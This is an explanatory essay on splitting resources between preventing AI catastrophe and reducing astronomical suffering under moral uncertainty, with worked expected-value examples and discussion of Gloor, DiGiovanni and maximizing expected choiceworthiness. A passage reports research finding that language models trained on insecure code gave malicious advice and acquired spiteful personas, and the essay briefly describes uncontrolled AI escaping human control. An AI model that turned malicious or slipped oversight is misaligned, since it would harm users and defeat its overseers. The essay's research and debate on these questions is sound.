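# Dividing effort between preventing AI catastrophe and reducing suffering risks under moral uncertainty

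## Two kinds of work on AI risk and the moral question between them

People who want to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence can put money or time into two kinds of work. Prevention lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Mitigation reduces the suffering that a catastrophe would involve without changing its probability. The best way to divide a fixed budget between them depends partly on the moral question of whether equal amounts of happiness and suffering count equally or suffering counts for more. Many people are unsure of the answer, and philosophers have developed several procedures for acting under this kind of uncertainty. These procedures can lead to very different divisions of the same budget.

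### Prevention, mitigation and s-risks

*The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bluntly expresses the usual motive for prevention. MIRI's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In a typical prevention project, researchers look for a reliable way to give an AI system the goals its designers intend, for example by having it learn them from human behaviour. If the method works, a powerful system is less likely to pursue other goals and escape human control.

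Mitigation starts from the possibility that such methods fail. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Lukas Gloor (2016) proposed research on backup goals. Designers would give a system a main goal and a simpler, less ambitious one that takes over if the main goal, as implemented, does not meet certain safety criteria. Humans might still die out or lose control, but the system would be less likely to create large numbers of suffering minds. Gloor notes that it would be difficult to get people with different values to agree on the criteria, and to make the backup take over in the right circumstances and no others.

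An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala, who researches s-risks, described this as severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Such suffering becomes conceivable if civilisation spreads through space, or if computers come to run minds that can feel, a controversial idea in philosophy. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that is a by-product of some large project, suffering inflicted on purpose, and suffering from natural processes that nobody intervenes to stop.

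S-risks differ from extinction risks because either outcome can occur without the other. An AI system that killed everyone quickly and then built only unfeeling machines would cause extinction with comparatively little suffering. Humans could also survive and cause astronomical suffering if they took something like factory farming to other planets.

### Gloor's case for fail-safe measures

Gloor wrote his report for the organisation now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, and he credits the report's central idea to Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. Gloor calls a measure "fail-safe" if it reduces the suffering an AI would cause if control fails.

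The argument begins with how much has to go right for a very good outcome. The right people have to build the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), know which values it should have, find a way to put those values in, and guard the system against failures that are hard to foresee. The bad outcomes vary greatly in severity, and Gloor sorts them into three types.

- Controlled AI gone bad: the builders give the AI exactly the goals they wanted, and the goals are bad. They might have left out the suffering of animals or simulated minds, or they might want to punish sinners.
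- Near misses: careful builders get it almost right. Suppose they try to specify humanlike beings and the conditions in which such beings flourish. A programming mistake makes the conditions miserable, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with these beings.
- Uncontrolled AI: the system has goals that nobody intended, and these probably have nothing to do with sentient beings. Suffering would come in as a side effect, through worker programs that can feel, detailed simulations of evolution, or wars with other AIs.

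Uncontrolled AIs could also differ greatly in how much suffering they cause. Gloor compares an AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible with one that only tries to protect a single paperclip. The maximizer could use all matter for paperclips, so running simulations would leave it with fewer of them. The protector needs almost no resources to meet its goal, so it could use the rest for simulations and other computations that might contain suffering. Both could be equally fatal to humanity. A donor who considers only the probability of extinction would therefore see no difference between them, whereas mitigation tries to make the failure that causes less suffering more likely.

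Gloor thinks this work is promising because few people do it, people with many different values could support it, and avoiding a set of terrible outcomes should take less precision than reaching one excellent outcome. The last reason is plausible, but it does not show that any particular measure would work. Gloor also concedes that graceful failure is hard to arrange in AI projects that take no safety precautions, since someone first has to persuade the developers to care.

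Gloor's "fail-safe" label covers more than strict mitigation. It includes ordinary safety research that starts with the problems behind the worst near misses, and research on control or shutdown mechanisms for the kind of AI whose failure would be worst. Both are partly prevention because they change which failures happen. Backup goals are a clearer case of mitigation because they take the failure as given. Near misses also complicate prevention, because on Gloor's account, safety research that gets a system most of the way to human values could end in more suffering than no control at all.

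### Who works on mitigation in 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, researches how to reduce s-risks from advanced AI. Its *Summer Update 2026* describes two streams of work. One is empirical and studies "personas", bundles of traits that language models pick up in training, especially malicious traits such as spitefulness and sadism. The background is a study, listed among the 2026 outputs on CLR's *Research* page, in which Jan Betley, Niels Warncke of CLR and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure computer code. The models began to give malicious advice on unrelated matters, with misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases. CLR researchers have since worked on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training they add an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted trait. When they later remove the instruction, the model shows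 much less of the trait than a model trained without it.

CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* explains that CLR chose this topic because malicious personas are an alignment failure of special concern for s-risks. A powerful AI that is indifferent to people may kill them, while a spiteful one may have a reason to keep them alive and hurt them. The research is also useful for ordinary safety, and developers of commercial models have taken it up, so it is partly prevention and partly mitigation.

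CLR's other stream of work deals with conflict between AI systems. Here CLR studies "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how an agent bargains that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. In one version, agents whose demands clash renegotiate instead of ending in conflict. CLR has begun drafting policies on this for AI companies.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) does more teaching and moral philosophy. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* lists plans for 2026 that include an introductory fellowship on s-risks, research on suffering-focused ethics and a new book by Magnus Vinding. CRS hoped to raise only $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff, and CLR sought only $400,000 towards its 2026 budget. CRS has also turned to policy with *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*, which warns that AI could increase suffering by intensifying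 conflict or amplifying harmful institutions.

*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, July 2026) made a broader case to policymakers and AI developers. It discusses human misuse of AI and uncontrolled misaligned AI, but emphasizes uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. Such a system might scale up factory farming or lock in present indifference to animals. Technical alignment would not help, because the values themselves are at fault. Neither prevention in the usual sense nor a backup goal addresses this danger directly. Gloor also treated work on improving values as separate from his fail-safe measures.

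### How much suffering counts

Suppose we could measure the happiness and suffering in a future in units of equal size. The main moral views differ in how much happiness, if any, makes up for one unit of suffering.

- On the symmetric view, the value of the future is H − S. Classical utilitarianism is the best-known example.
- On a view with a finite factor, the value is H − kS, where k is greater than 1. If k is 10, it takes ten units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering.
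- On a threshold view, happiness can make up for mild suffering, but no amount of it makes up for suffering beyond a certain intensity, such as torture.
- On a lexical view, less suffering always comes first. Happiness decides only between futures with equal suffering, much as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only when the first letters match.
- On the most extreme view only suffering counts. The value is −S, and happiness does not even break ties.

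All of these except the symmetric view are suffering-focused. Authors use the labels differently; DiGiovanni, for example, also applies "lexical" to threshold views. A related position, the Asymmetry, holds that it is bad to create a life with more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create a happy one. People can hold it without giving suffering priority in existing lives.

The symmetric view appeals to people who think that great happiness matters in its own right and with an urgency comparable to that of suffering, so that enough of it can outweigh even severe suffering. Others dislike the view's implications at large scales. Gloor imagines a superintelligence that maximizes happiness minus suffering and ignores all other values. It would avoid causing suffering, all else equal. But if precautions slowed the production of happy simulated minds, it might skip them and accept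 vast accidental suffering. Gloor suggests that an AI willing to compromise might avoid most of that suffering while giving up no more than 15% of the happiness. A strict maximizer would reject that compromise whenever the lost happiness was greater than the suffering avoided.

Suffering-focused views draw support from a common intuition, reported by DiGiovanni, that one more miserable life is just as bad however many already exist, while each additional happy life adds less value than the one before. The main objection is that if only suffering counts, a painless end to all sentient life would be the best possible outcome. Some advocates take this danger seriously. David Pearce's *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (2026) argues for abolishing suffering through AI and biotechnology, but lists a superintelligence with that aim as a possible existential risk. The objection applies almost as strongly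 to lexical views, and also to threshold views if the future contains any suffering beyond the threshold. It is much weaker against views that give suffering greater weight by a finite factor, since a happy enough future is still better than none.

### Moral and empirical uncertainty

How to divide effort between the two kinds of work depends on an empirical question as well as on how much suffering counts morally. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2020) separates the moral question from the empirical question of how much suffering the future is likely to contain and how effectively anyone can reduce it. If there will be little suffering anyway, only strongly suffering-focused views make reducing it the priority, but a much wider range of views do so if a moral catastrophe on a huge scale is likely.

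Opinions on the facts differ widely. Optimists point out that technology makes it easier to get what one wants without hurting anyone, and that few people want to cause harm for its own sake. Pessimists cite factory farming, which killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 and about 70 billion a year by 2020, during decades in which human life arguably improved. 80,000 Hours, in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, similarly notes that atrocities in general have persisted alongside great abundance. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, whereas Sotala mentioned colleagues who thought risks of extreme suffering might be more likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, one anonymous participant put the chance of AI systems that can suffer at 0.0001%,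 or one in a million, but added that the resulting suffering could exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. That is one person's guess, but it illustrates a problem with estimates in this area, which is that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can give almost any result.

Two people with the same morals can therefore disagree about the split. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both hold the symmetric view and agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is. The optimist believes that one catastrophe in a thousand would contain astronomical suffering, while the pessimist believes that one in five would (both figures are invented). If a mitigation project would remove the same fraction of that suffering in either case, the pessimist expects 200 times as much good from it. The pessimist also expects more good from prevention, but by a smaller factor, because part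 of what prevention saves is a good future, which both value equally. So the pessimist has reason to put a larger share of the money into mitigation.

Some people also doubt that mitigation works. One contributor to the forum thread *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* had come to doubt that anyone can tell whether interventions against s-risks reduce total suffering or increase it. CLR acknowledges that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and it researches when its own measures might backfire. In *Facing Up to the Worst* (2025), CRS accepts that a fellow on its course may reasonably conclude that s-risks are too unlikely or too intractable to be the top priority. Someone who shares these doubts might put no effort into mitigation even if they believe that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness.

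More evidence could in principle narrow such disagreements, but it is less clear what would settle the moral question. Gloor argues that nearly everyone can at least tolerate fail-safe measures, and DiGiovanni adds that moral views agree more about the badness of severe suffering than about what is positively good. But a person can approve of mitigation and still think prevention is a better use of the money. DiGiovanni also reports an argument for putting extinction first: if humanity survives, it can continue to reflect and correct its moral mistakes later. He replies that s-risks also tend to arise in futures where human values are no longer in control, so wanting to keep options open does not by itself favour work against extinction.

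Weighing the views against each other requires two quantities, credence and choiceworthiness. Credence is the probability a person gives to a moral view being correct; someone might have a credence of 70% in the symmetric view and 30% in a suffering-focused one. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option, expressed as a number. To maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC), a person averages each option's choiceworthiness over the moral views, weighted by credence, and picks the option with the highest average. In a moral parliament, the person imagines an assembly in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates vote or bargain over what to do. Under worldview diversification, the person divides the budget among several outlooks and spends each share by that outlook's own standards.

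## What prevention and mitigation are worth on each moral view

To average moral views or model bargaining between them, we first need to know how much prevention and mitigation are worth on each view. We can calculate these values easily in a small example with invented numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose the future can turn out in three ways. In the good future, there is no AI catastrophe, and a great many happy beings live. In an empty failure, AI destroys humanity and leaves nothing that can feel. In a suffering failure, the catastrophe causes suffering on an astronomical scale. The probability of failure is 20%, and 5% of failures are suffering failures, so the overall chance of a suffering failure is 1%.

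If a donor spends the whole budget on prevention, the probability of failure falls from 20% to 19%, and the mix of failures stays the same. If the donor spends it all on mitigation, the probability of failure stays at 20%, but the share of suffering failures falls from 5% to 3%.

| Outcome | Neither | All on prevention | All on mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Empty failure | 19% | 18.05% | 19.4% |
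| Suffering failure | 1% | 0.95% | 0.6% |

On the symmetric view, let the good future be worth +100, an empty failure 0 and a suffering failure −100. Prevention makes the good future one percentage point more likely, which is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1.00. It also makes a suffering failure 0.05 percentage points less likely, which adds 0.05, for a total of 1.05. Mitigation makes a suffering failure 0.4 percentage points less likely, which is worth 0.40. Prevention is therefore more than two and a half times as valuable.

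If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the suffering failure stays at −100 and the good future drops to +10. Prevention is then worth 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, while mitigation is still worth 0.40, so mitigation is better by about the same margin. Keeping the good future at +100 and moving the suffering failure to −1,000 would multiply both results by ten and leave their ratio unchanged. The choice of scale matters only when comparing this view with another.

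The two views agree on what mitigation is worth because it turns failures that contain suffering into empty ones and doesn't affect happiness. They differ on prevention, which is worth 1.05 units on the symmetric view, with 1.00 of that coming from the happiness it saves. Giving suffering ten times the weight of happiness reduces that 1.00 to 0.10.

The ranking changes well before the weight on suffering reaches ten. If suffering counts k times as much as happiness, prevention is worth 1/k + 0.05. This equals mitigation's 0.40 when k is about 2.9, so a donor who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness prefers mitigation. But this threshold is low because suffering failures are assumed to be fairly common. If they make up only 0.05% of failures, a hundredth of the original share, and mitigation still removes two fifths of them, the ranking changes only when k reaches about 286.

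### Gloor's upside-focused and downside-focused views

In work published after his report on fail-safe measures, Gloor sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. A view is "downside-focused" if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely, and "upside-focused" if it mainly recommends making very good futures more likely. Unlike the distinction between symmetric and suffering-focused views, this one depends on how the world is. Gloor counts classical utilitarianism as upside-focused because he thinks there is more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. The same theory would become downside-focused if the future looked bleak enough and efforts to fill it with happiness looked hopeless.

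As a rough cut-off, Gloor classes a view as downside-focused if it makes reducing extreme suffering at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness. His own guess was around 100, and he added the larger figure to be cautious. He thinks that priorities are less clear at lower weights and depend on the details of the view. The tenfold view is well below this cut-off and favours mitigation only because suffering failures are so common in the example. If they were a hundred times rarer, the switching point would be 286, which is within Gloor's range.

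The cut-off also depends on what people are comparing. Happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, so "100 times as important" means little until someone specifies the two experiences. Gloor has in mind the most intense happiness and the most intense suffering that an advanced civilisation could produce, neither of which anyone alive has felt. Many people report that, within the limits of human biology, suffering can be much stronger than happiness. One explanation is that natural selection limited pleasure more than pain, because an animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure would stop looking for food, whereas animals were less likely to give themselves unlimited pain. If that is right, technology might remove the difference. Others think the difference is part of the nature of happiness and suffering, and that creating even perfect happiness will never be as urgent as stopping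 torture.

Gloor uses a thought experiment to show what a downside-focused view implies. Suppose 10% of possible futures are "business as usual", in which life on Earth continues indefinitely with today's poverty, disease and factory farms. In another 10%, civilisation spreads through space and creates suffering on a vast scale with almost no happiness. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering. Another would make the second kind of future just one percentage point less likely. The second project prevents far more suffering, because all the suffering on one planet is tiny compared with suffering across galaxies. For an upside-focused person, the biggest gain comes from moving from a small paradise on Earth to one that fills many galaxies.

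### Futures that are good on one view and bad on another

The good future considered so far contains no suffering, so it is good on nearly every view. A real future with trillions of happy beings would probably also contain some miserable ones. In a philosophy master's thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) worked out when two views would disagree about such a future.

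The first quantity, N, describes the moral view. It is the value of creating a life with more happiness than suffering, divided by the disvalue of creating a life with an equal surplus of suffering. N is 1 on the symmetric view and 0 on views that give happy lives no weight. If unhappy lives count ten times as much, N is 1/10. N is the inverse of the factor k used above, except that Rozendal applies it to whole lives, so suffering within a life that is happy overall is offset before any weighting.

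The second quantity, E, describes the future itself. It is the total well-being in all the happy lives divided by the total ill-being in all the unhappy ones. A future is better than extinction on a given view if N × E is greater than 1. When someone is unsure between several views, the views disagree about any future for which

1/N(largest) < E < 1/N(smallest).

Rozendal calls this range the disagreement zone. For the symmetric and tenfold views, it runs from 1 to 10, so a future with more happiness than suffering, but less than ten times as much, is better than extinction on the first view and worse on the second.

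"Decent & Big", one of the thesis's illustrative futures, contains 10²¹ happy lives and half as many unhappy ones, with equal average intensity, so E is 2. This future is worth +0.5 × 10²⁴ on the symmetric view and −0.4 × 10²⁴ on the tenfold view. A larger population would make it better on the symmetric view and worse on the tenfold view, widening the gap between them.

The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose the good future contains 20 units of suffering alongside its 100 units of happiness, so that E is 5. On the symmetric view, the good future is worth 80, and prevention is worth 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85. On the tenfold view, it is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so making it one percentage point more likely does harm, and prevention is worth −0.10 + 0.05 = −0.05. Mitigation is still worth 0.40 on both views.

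If only suffering counts, less suffering in the good future is enough to make prevention's value negative. A good future with 10 units of suffering is worth −10, because its happiness adds nothing, and prevention again scores −0.05. Prevention replaces a failure with a good future, and the average failure in the example contains 5 units of suffering (5% of failures contain 100 units and the rest contain none). Prevention is therefore an improvement when the good future contains fewer than 5 units and a loss when it contains more. The same holds on a lexical view, which ranks outcomes by suffering first.

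Neither Gloor nor DiGiovanni treats a negative score as a reason to make extinction more likely. Gloor thinks people should not sabotage one another's efforts over differences in values. DiGiovanni adds that violent or disruptive action would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, might cause other catastrophes, and is hard for anyone unsure about morality to justify.

### Survival and the spread of suffering

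Whether prevention scores positively or negatively on a strongly suffering-focused view is therefore an empirical question. It depends on how much suffering a surviving civilisation would cause and how much there would be if humanity failed, and the answers may differ between kinds of catastrophe.

A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would be close to an empty failure, because there would be no humans to spread into space and perhaps no one else to do it either. Gloor therefore thinks that preventing extinction from causes other than AI looks weak on downside-focused views, and possibly harmful. He guesses that roughly 80–90% of large catastrophes of these kinds would only delay the spread into space, since some people would survive and rebuild. Preventing all of them would then make it 10–20% more likely that civilisation eventually spreads. It would also avoid the risk that a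 rebuilt civilisation would have worse values or more dangerous politics than the present one. Gloor tentatively concludes that this benefit does not make up for the added risk of astronomical suffering, though he says extinction risk is the part of his analysis he knows least about.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Like Gloor, they assume that nearly everything of value or disvalue lies in futures where civilisation spreads through space. They first tried projecting today's populations of humans, farmed animals and wild animals into space. The resulting future was good if they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, and bad if they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

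Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is that people with advanced technology will be able to shape the world to their wishes, and that these wishes are unlikely to be the exact opposite of what we would value after careful reflection, though they might match it or be unrelated to it. If so, future people will use far more resources to create happiness on purpose than to create suffering on purpose. Most suffering would be a side effect of other activities, such as the suffering of sentient computer programs that do useful work and whose welfare nobody considers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the deliberate happiness could plausibly outweigh this suffering, and conclude that spreading into space would be bad only on fairly strongly suffering-focused views.

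They also offer several reasons that are meant to carry weight even with people who hold such views:

- If humans die out, another species or an alien civilisation might fill the same part of space, and its values would probably be further from ours.
- Future people might discover suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it.
- Work against extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes, which could lead to arms races and crueller values. They estimate that the long-term benefit of this is about half as large as the benefit of avoiding extinction itself.
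- Such work often promotes international cooperation, which lowers the risk of many other bad outcomes.

They combine these points to argue that targeted work to prevent extinction looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral" even on the most sceptical moral view they can construct. Rozendal makes a similar point about smaller catastrophes, arguing that reducing the sources of extinction risk could be worthwhile even if the expected future is worse than extinction.

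In a long critique of this case, DiGiovanni argues that the value of reducing extinction risk is not robustly positive, and that people who care about the long term have better options, such as reducing s-risks. Part of his critique is moral. On the symmetric view, a world of flawless, very happy lives can be worse than a world with any number of lives of pure agony, if the second world also contains enough lives that are barely worth living. DiGiovanni thinks this implication, called the Very Repugnant Conclusion, is a strong reason to reject the symmetric view. But he acknowledges that it also follows from views that give suffering a finite extra weight, since multiplying the number of mildly happy lives by that weight restores the conclusion. The argument therefore supports threshold and lexical views much more than the tenfold view in the example.

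A common reply is that human minds cannot grasp how much happiness a huge population would contain, so our intuitions undervalue it. DiGiovanni answers that other biases lead us to overvalue life. Evolution favours creatures that think their lives are worth living however much they suffer, and people may keep quiet about pessimistic views for fear of seeming ungrateful. Each side can attribute the other's intuitions to bias, which is a reason to remain uncertain about the moral question.

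The rest of DiGiovanni's critique concerns the forecasts. He expects the values that last to be the ones that spread best, and those will tend to favour more life, with more suffering as a by-product. Even the considered preferences of future people might therefore lead to a bad result. He also points out that many people think a valuable life needs several things at once, such as happiness, freedom, knowledge and real relationships, whereas suffering needs only one. If they are right, a future that lacks some of these things might contain little of value but a great deal of suffering. This argument applies even to people who give suffering no extra weight.

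DiGiovanni states when the danger from other civilisations would reverse the conclusion. Let p be the probability that another civilisation spreads through our part of space if humans die out, and let x be how many times worse that would be than human expansion. For a person who thinks human expansion is bad, preventing extinction is an improvement only if x is greater than 1/p. If p were 25%, for instance, the other civilisation's expansion would have to be more than four times as bad as ours. The real requirement is somewhat stricter, because a new species on Earth would need millions of years to evolve, and in that time more of the universe would move out of reach.

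The case for relieving suffering elsewhere also depends on a guess. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future people will devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would approve of as to goals directly opposed to them. DiGiovanni thinks 10 to 1 is the most that anyone can justify, and with that ratio Brauner and Grosse-Holz's calculation shows more suffering created than relieved. Nobody has evidence that favors one ratio over the other, so this argument should have little influence on a donor's decision.

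Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who recommend DiGiovanni's critique, wrote another response as an exercise in arguing against the original article. One member of the team argued that extinction might be good but ended up unconvinced. An advanced AI that deliberately creates value seems much more likely than one that deliberately creates suffering, and such extreme outcomes dominate the average. This is a good argument on the symmetric view, but it fails if only suffering counts, because the best outcomes then add nothing to the average.

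The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim that preventing extinction is positive on average is compatible with DiGiovanni's claim that it isn't positive on every reasonable view. They also agree that leaving the decision about space to wiser descendants adds little to the case for preventing extinction, since descendants wise enough to forgo expansion for moral reasons would probably have expanded carefully anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that people with very suffering-focused views would probably find other work more attractive, including research on avoiding the worst AI failures.

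### AI catastrophes and near misses

An AI catastrophe is less likely to leave space empty than extinction caused by a virus, which might remove the risk of astronomical suffering. An uncontrolled superintelligence would probably seek resources for whatever goal it had, and most resources are in space. The worker programs and simulations it ran there might contain suffering, as described in Gloor's earlier report. Extinction caused by AI therefore does not remove the risk in the same way.

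For this reason Gloor thinks AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend, is probably also good on downside-focused views. An AI that cared about suffering could still use simulations and worker programs, but it would run fewer or less detailed simulations and accept some loss of efficiency to keep the programs happy. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that reducing the risk of extinction by misaligned AI is probably positive even on their most sceptical view. DiGiovanni is less sure, and very tentatively considers it plausible that uncontrolled AIs spreading through space would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

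In the worked example, this disagreement is about whether the good future contains more or less suffering than an average failure, which contains 5 units. If uncontrolled AI usually creates suffering, an average failure contains more than 5 units and prevention looks better. Prevention looks worse if uncontrolled AI usually creates machinery that feels nothing. On the symmetric view, the answer hardly matters because most of prevention's value comes from the happiness it saves.

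The example leaves out that alignment work can change the mix of failures as well as their number. It may make near misses more likely, along with AIs that faithfully follow their builders' bad values. Gloor's later analysis adds that a hostile AI might threaten to create suffering unless an AI with human values gives in. Such a threat would be pointless against an AI that did not care about suffering.

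Gloor expects most flawed attempts at alignment to cause no more suffering than an ordinary uncontrolled AI, but a few could cause far more. He therefore thinks that, on downside-focused views, alignment work is probably good on average but could turn out anywhere from very good to very bad.

The result is sensitive to how alignment research changes the mix of remaining failures. Suppose again that a good future contains no suffering and that the research cuts the probability of failure from 20% to 19%, but that it also makes suffering failures a larger share of the failures that remain. If only suffering counts, the research does harm once that share rises from 5% to more than about 5.3%, because the total chance of a suffering failure is then higher than before. The limit is about 5.8% on the tenfold view and about 10.5% on the symmetric view. If the share doubled to 10%, prevention would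 still be worth +0.10 on the symmetric view, but −0.80 on the tenfold view. A near-miss effect too small to change a symmetric donor's decision could therefore reverse that of a suffering-focused donor.

These limits are invented, like the rest of the example, and nobody has measured how alignment work changes the mix of real failures. But they show why Gloor cares so much about which alignment work people do. He expects the field to be roughly neutral or slightly positive on downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they care a lot about avoiding them. He favours systems that people can correct or switch off, which would leave time to notice mistakes. He also suggests starting with AI that has a limited effect on the world and helps to prevent arms races, rather than trying to write a complete account of human values into an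 early system. He rates policy work against careless, hurried AI development highly on all views.

The example treats prevention and mitigation separately so that the value of each is clear. Some work does both, so a donor choosing between real projects would need to estimate both effects for each one.

### How each view alone would divide the budget

If every pound had the same effect, each view would recommend putting the whole budget into whichever kind of work it scored higher. In practice, the first money usually goes to the best projects and the most suitable people, and later money achieves less. A simple model of this makes the effect proportional to the square root of spending, so a quarter of the budget achieves half the effect of the whole budget.

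Let P be the value of spending everything on prevention and M the value of spending everything on mitigation. If a share x of the budget goes to prevention, the total value is

P√x + M√(1 − x).

This formula ignores a small overlap, since a failure that never happens does not need mitigation. In the example the overlap is worth at most 0.01 units. If P and M are both positive, the total is highest when the last pound spent on prevention adds as much as the last pound spent on mitigation, which happens at

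x = P² / (P² + M²).

On the symmetric view, P is 1.05 and M is 0.40, so x is about 87%. On the tenfold view, P is 0.15 and x is about 12%. If P is negative, the best share for prevention is zero.

| Moral view | Suffering in the good future | Prevention | Mitigation | Best share for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 87% |
| Suffering counts tenfold | 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 12% |
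| Only suffering counts | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.5% |
| Only suffering counts | 10 | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0% |

Because of diminishing returns, even a donor who is certain of one moral view can have a reason to fund both kinds of work. A donor certain of the symmetric view would put about 13% of the budget into mitigation, which would achieve more than a third of what mitigation could achieve with the whole budget. The total value would be 1.12, compared with 1.05 from prevention alone. A donor certain of the tenfold view would raise the total from 0.40 to about 0.43 by giving prevention 12% of the budget. But if only suffering counts and the good future contains 10 units of it, even the first pound spent on prevention does harm, so diminishing returns give no reason to spend it.

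## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness and the choice of a common unit

In the worked example, a donor certain of the symmetric view puts about 87% of the budget into prevention, while one certain that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness puts in about 12%. A donor unsure which view is right needs a way to combine these answers. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) treats the choice as an ordinary gamble, with moral views in place of possible states of the world. It works only if the two views share a common unit, and changing the unit can reverse the result.

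### The formula and the argument for it

Suppose a person has credence C₁ in one moral view, C₂ in another, and so on, with the credences adding up to 100%. Let CW₁(A) be the choiceworthiness of option A on the first view, CW₂(A) its choiceworthiness on the second, and so on. The expected choiceworthiness of A is

EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + …

According to MEC, the person should choose the option for which this sum is highest.

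MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, start from the standard theory of choice under factual uncertainty, in which people weight each possible result by its probability. The theory applies to all facts, including mathematical ones. Someone who has not worked out the thousadth digit of π should think there is a one in ten chance that it is a 7, and should be willing to pay $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is. The digit could not have been different, but the person still has to act on what they know. If moral truths are also necessary, that is no reason to treat uncertainty about them differently.

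In another of MacAskill and Ord's examples, Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, she might need to do a lot of research into her own doubt before deciding whether to eat chicken, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre. Donors can be in the same position. Someone who suspects that the best possible happiness matters less than the worst possible suffering may not know whether they doubt how good that happiness would feel or how much the feeling would count morally.

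MEC also accounts for how much is at stake on each view. Suppose someone could harm many people to spare others a slightly greater harm. This person has 51% credence in a view on which doing harm is no worse than allowing it, so acting would be slightly better than doing nothing. They have 49% credence in a view on which acting would be gravely wrong. It seems reckless to act just because the first view is slightly more likely.

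Sometimes the sensible choice is one that no view ranks first. Susan, a doctor, has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole dose would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and splitting it equally would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, so she knows it isn't the best option. But it is worth 49 on one view and 98 on the other, an average of 73.5. Giving the whole dose to either patient averages 50. MacAskill and Ord also favour splitting it, because either of the other choices risks a serious wrong.

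They leave open whether people should take a plain average or give extra weight to bad results, as some theories of risk allow. They claim that whichever rule is right for uncertainty about facts is also right for uncertainty about morality.

### Acting on one's favourite theory

A simpler approach is to act on whichever moral view seems most likely. Edward Gracely proposed this in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty, and Gustafsson and Torpman later defended a more elaborate version. MacAskill and Ord call the approach "My Favorite Theory". Its advantage is that it doesn't require comparing the stakes on different views. But in the worked example, lowering a donor's credence in the symmetric view from 51% to 49% would cut the share of the budget spent on prevention from 87% to 12%.

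The result also depends on how finely people divide up moral views. Suppose someone has 10% credence in the symmetric view and spreads the other 90% evenly over ten suffering-focused views, on which suffering counts 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 15 times as much as happiness. Each of these gets 9%, so the symmetric view is the favourite, even though the person is 90% sure that suffering should count at least six times as much as happiness. If they treated the ten views as versions of one view, that view would be the favourite and they would act on it instead.

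Gustafsson and Torpman suggest counting two views as one only if a person is certain that they will never disagree about what to do. A view that weights suffering 6 times as much and one that weights it 7 times as much could disagree about some choice, so they would count as separate. MacAskill and Ord object that, on this rule, a real person's credence in their favourite view will be tiny. The objection is serious here because the weight on suffering could be almost any number.

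A person could instead choose the option most likely to be right, however many views favour it. With the ten weights, that would be mitigation. But this rule still ignores the stakes, and it can lead people in a circle. MacAskill and Ord describe someone with about equal credence in three views who swaps option A for B, B for C, and C for a fourth option, each time because two of the three favour the swap. Yet all three views rank the fourth option below A.

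### Why the average needs a common unit

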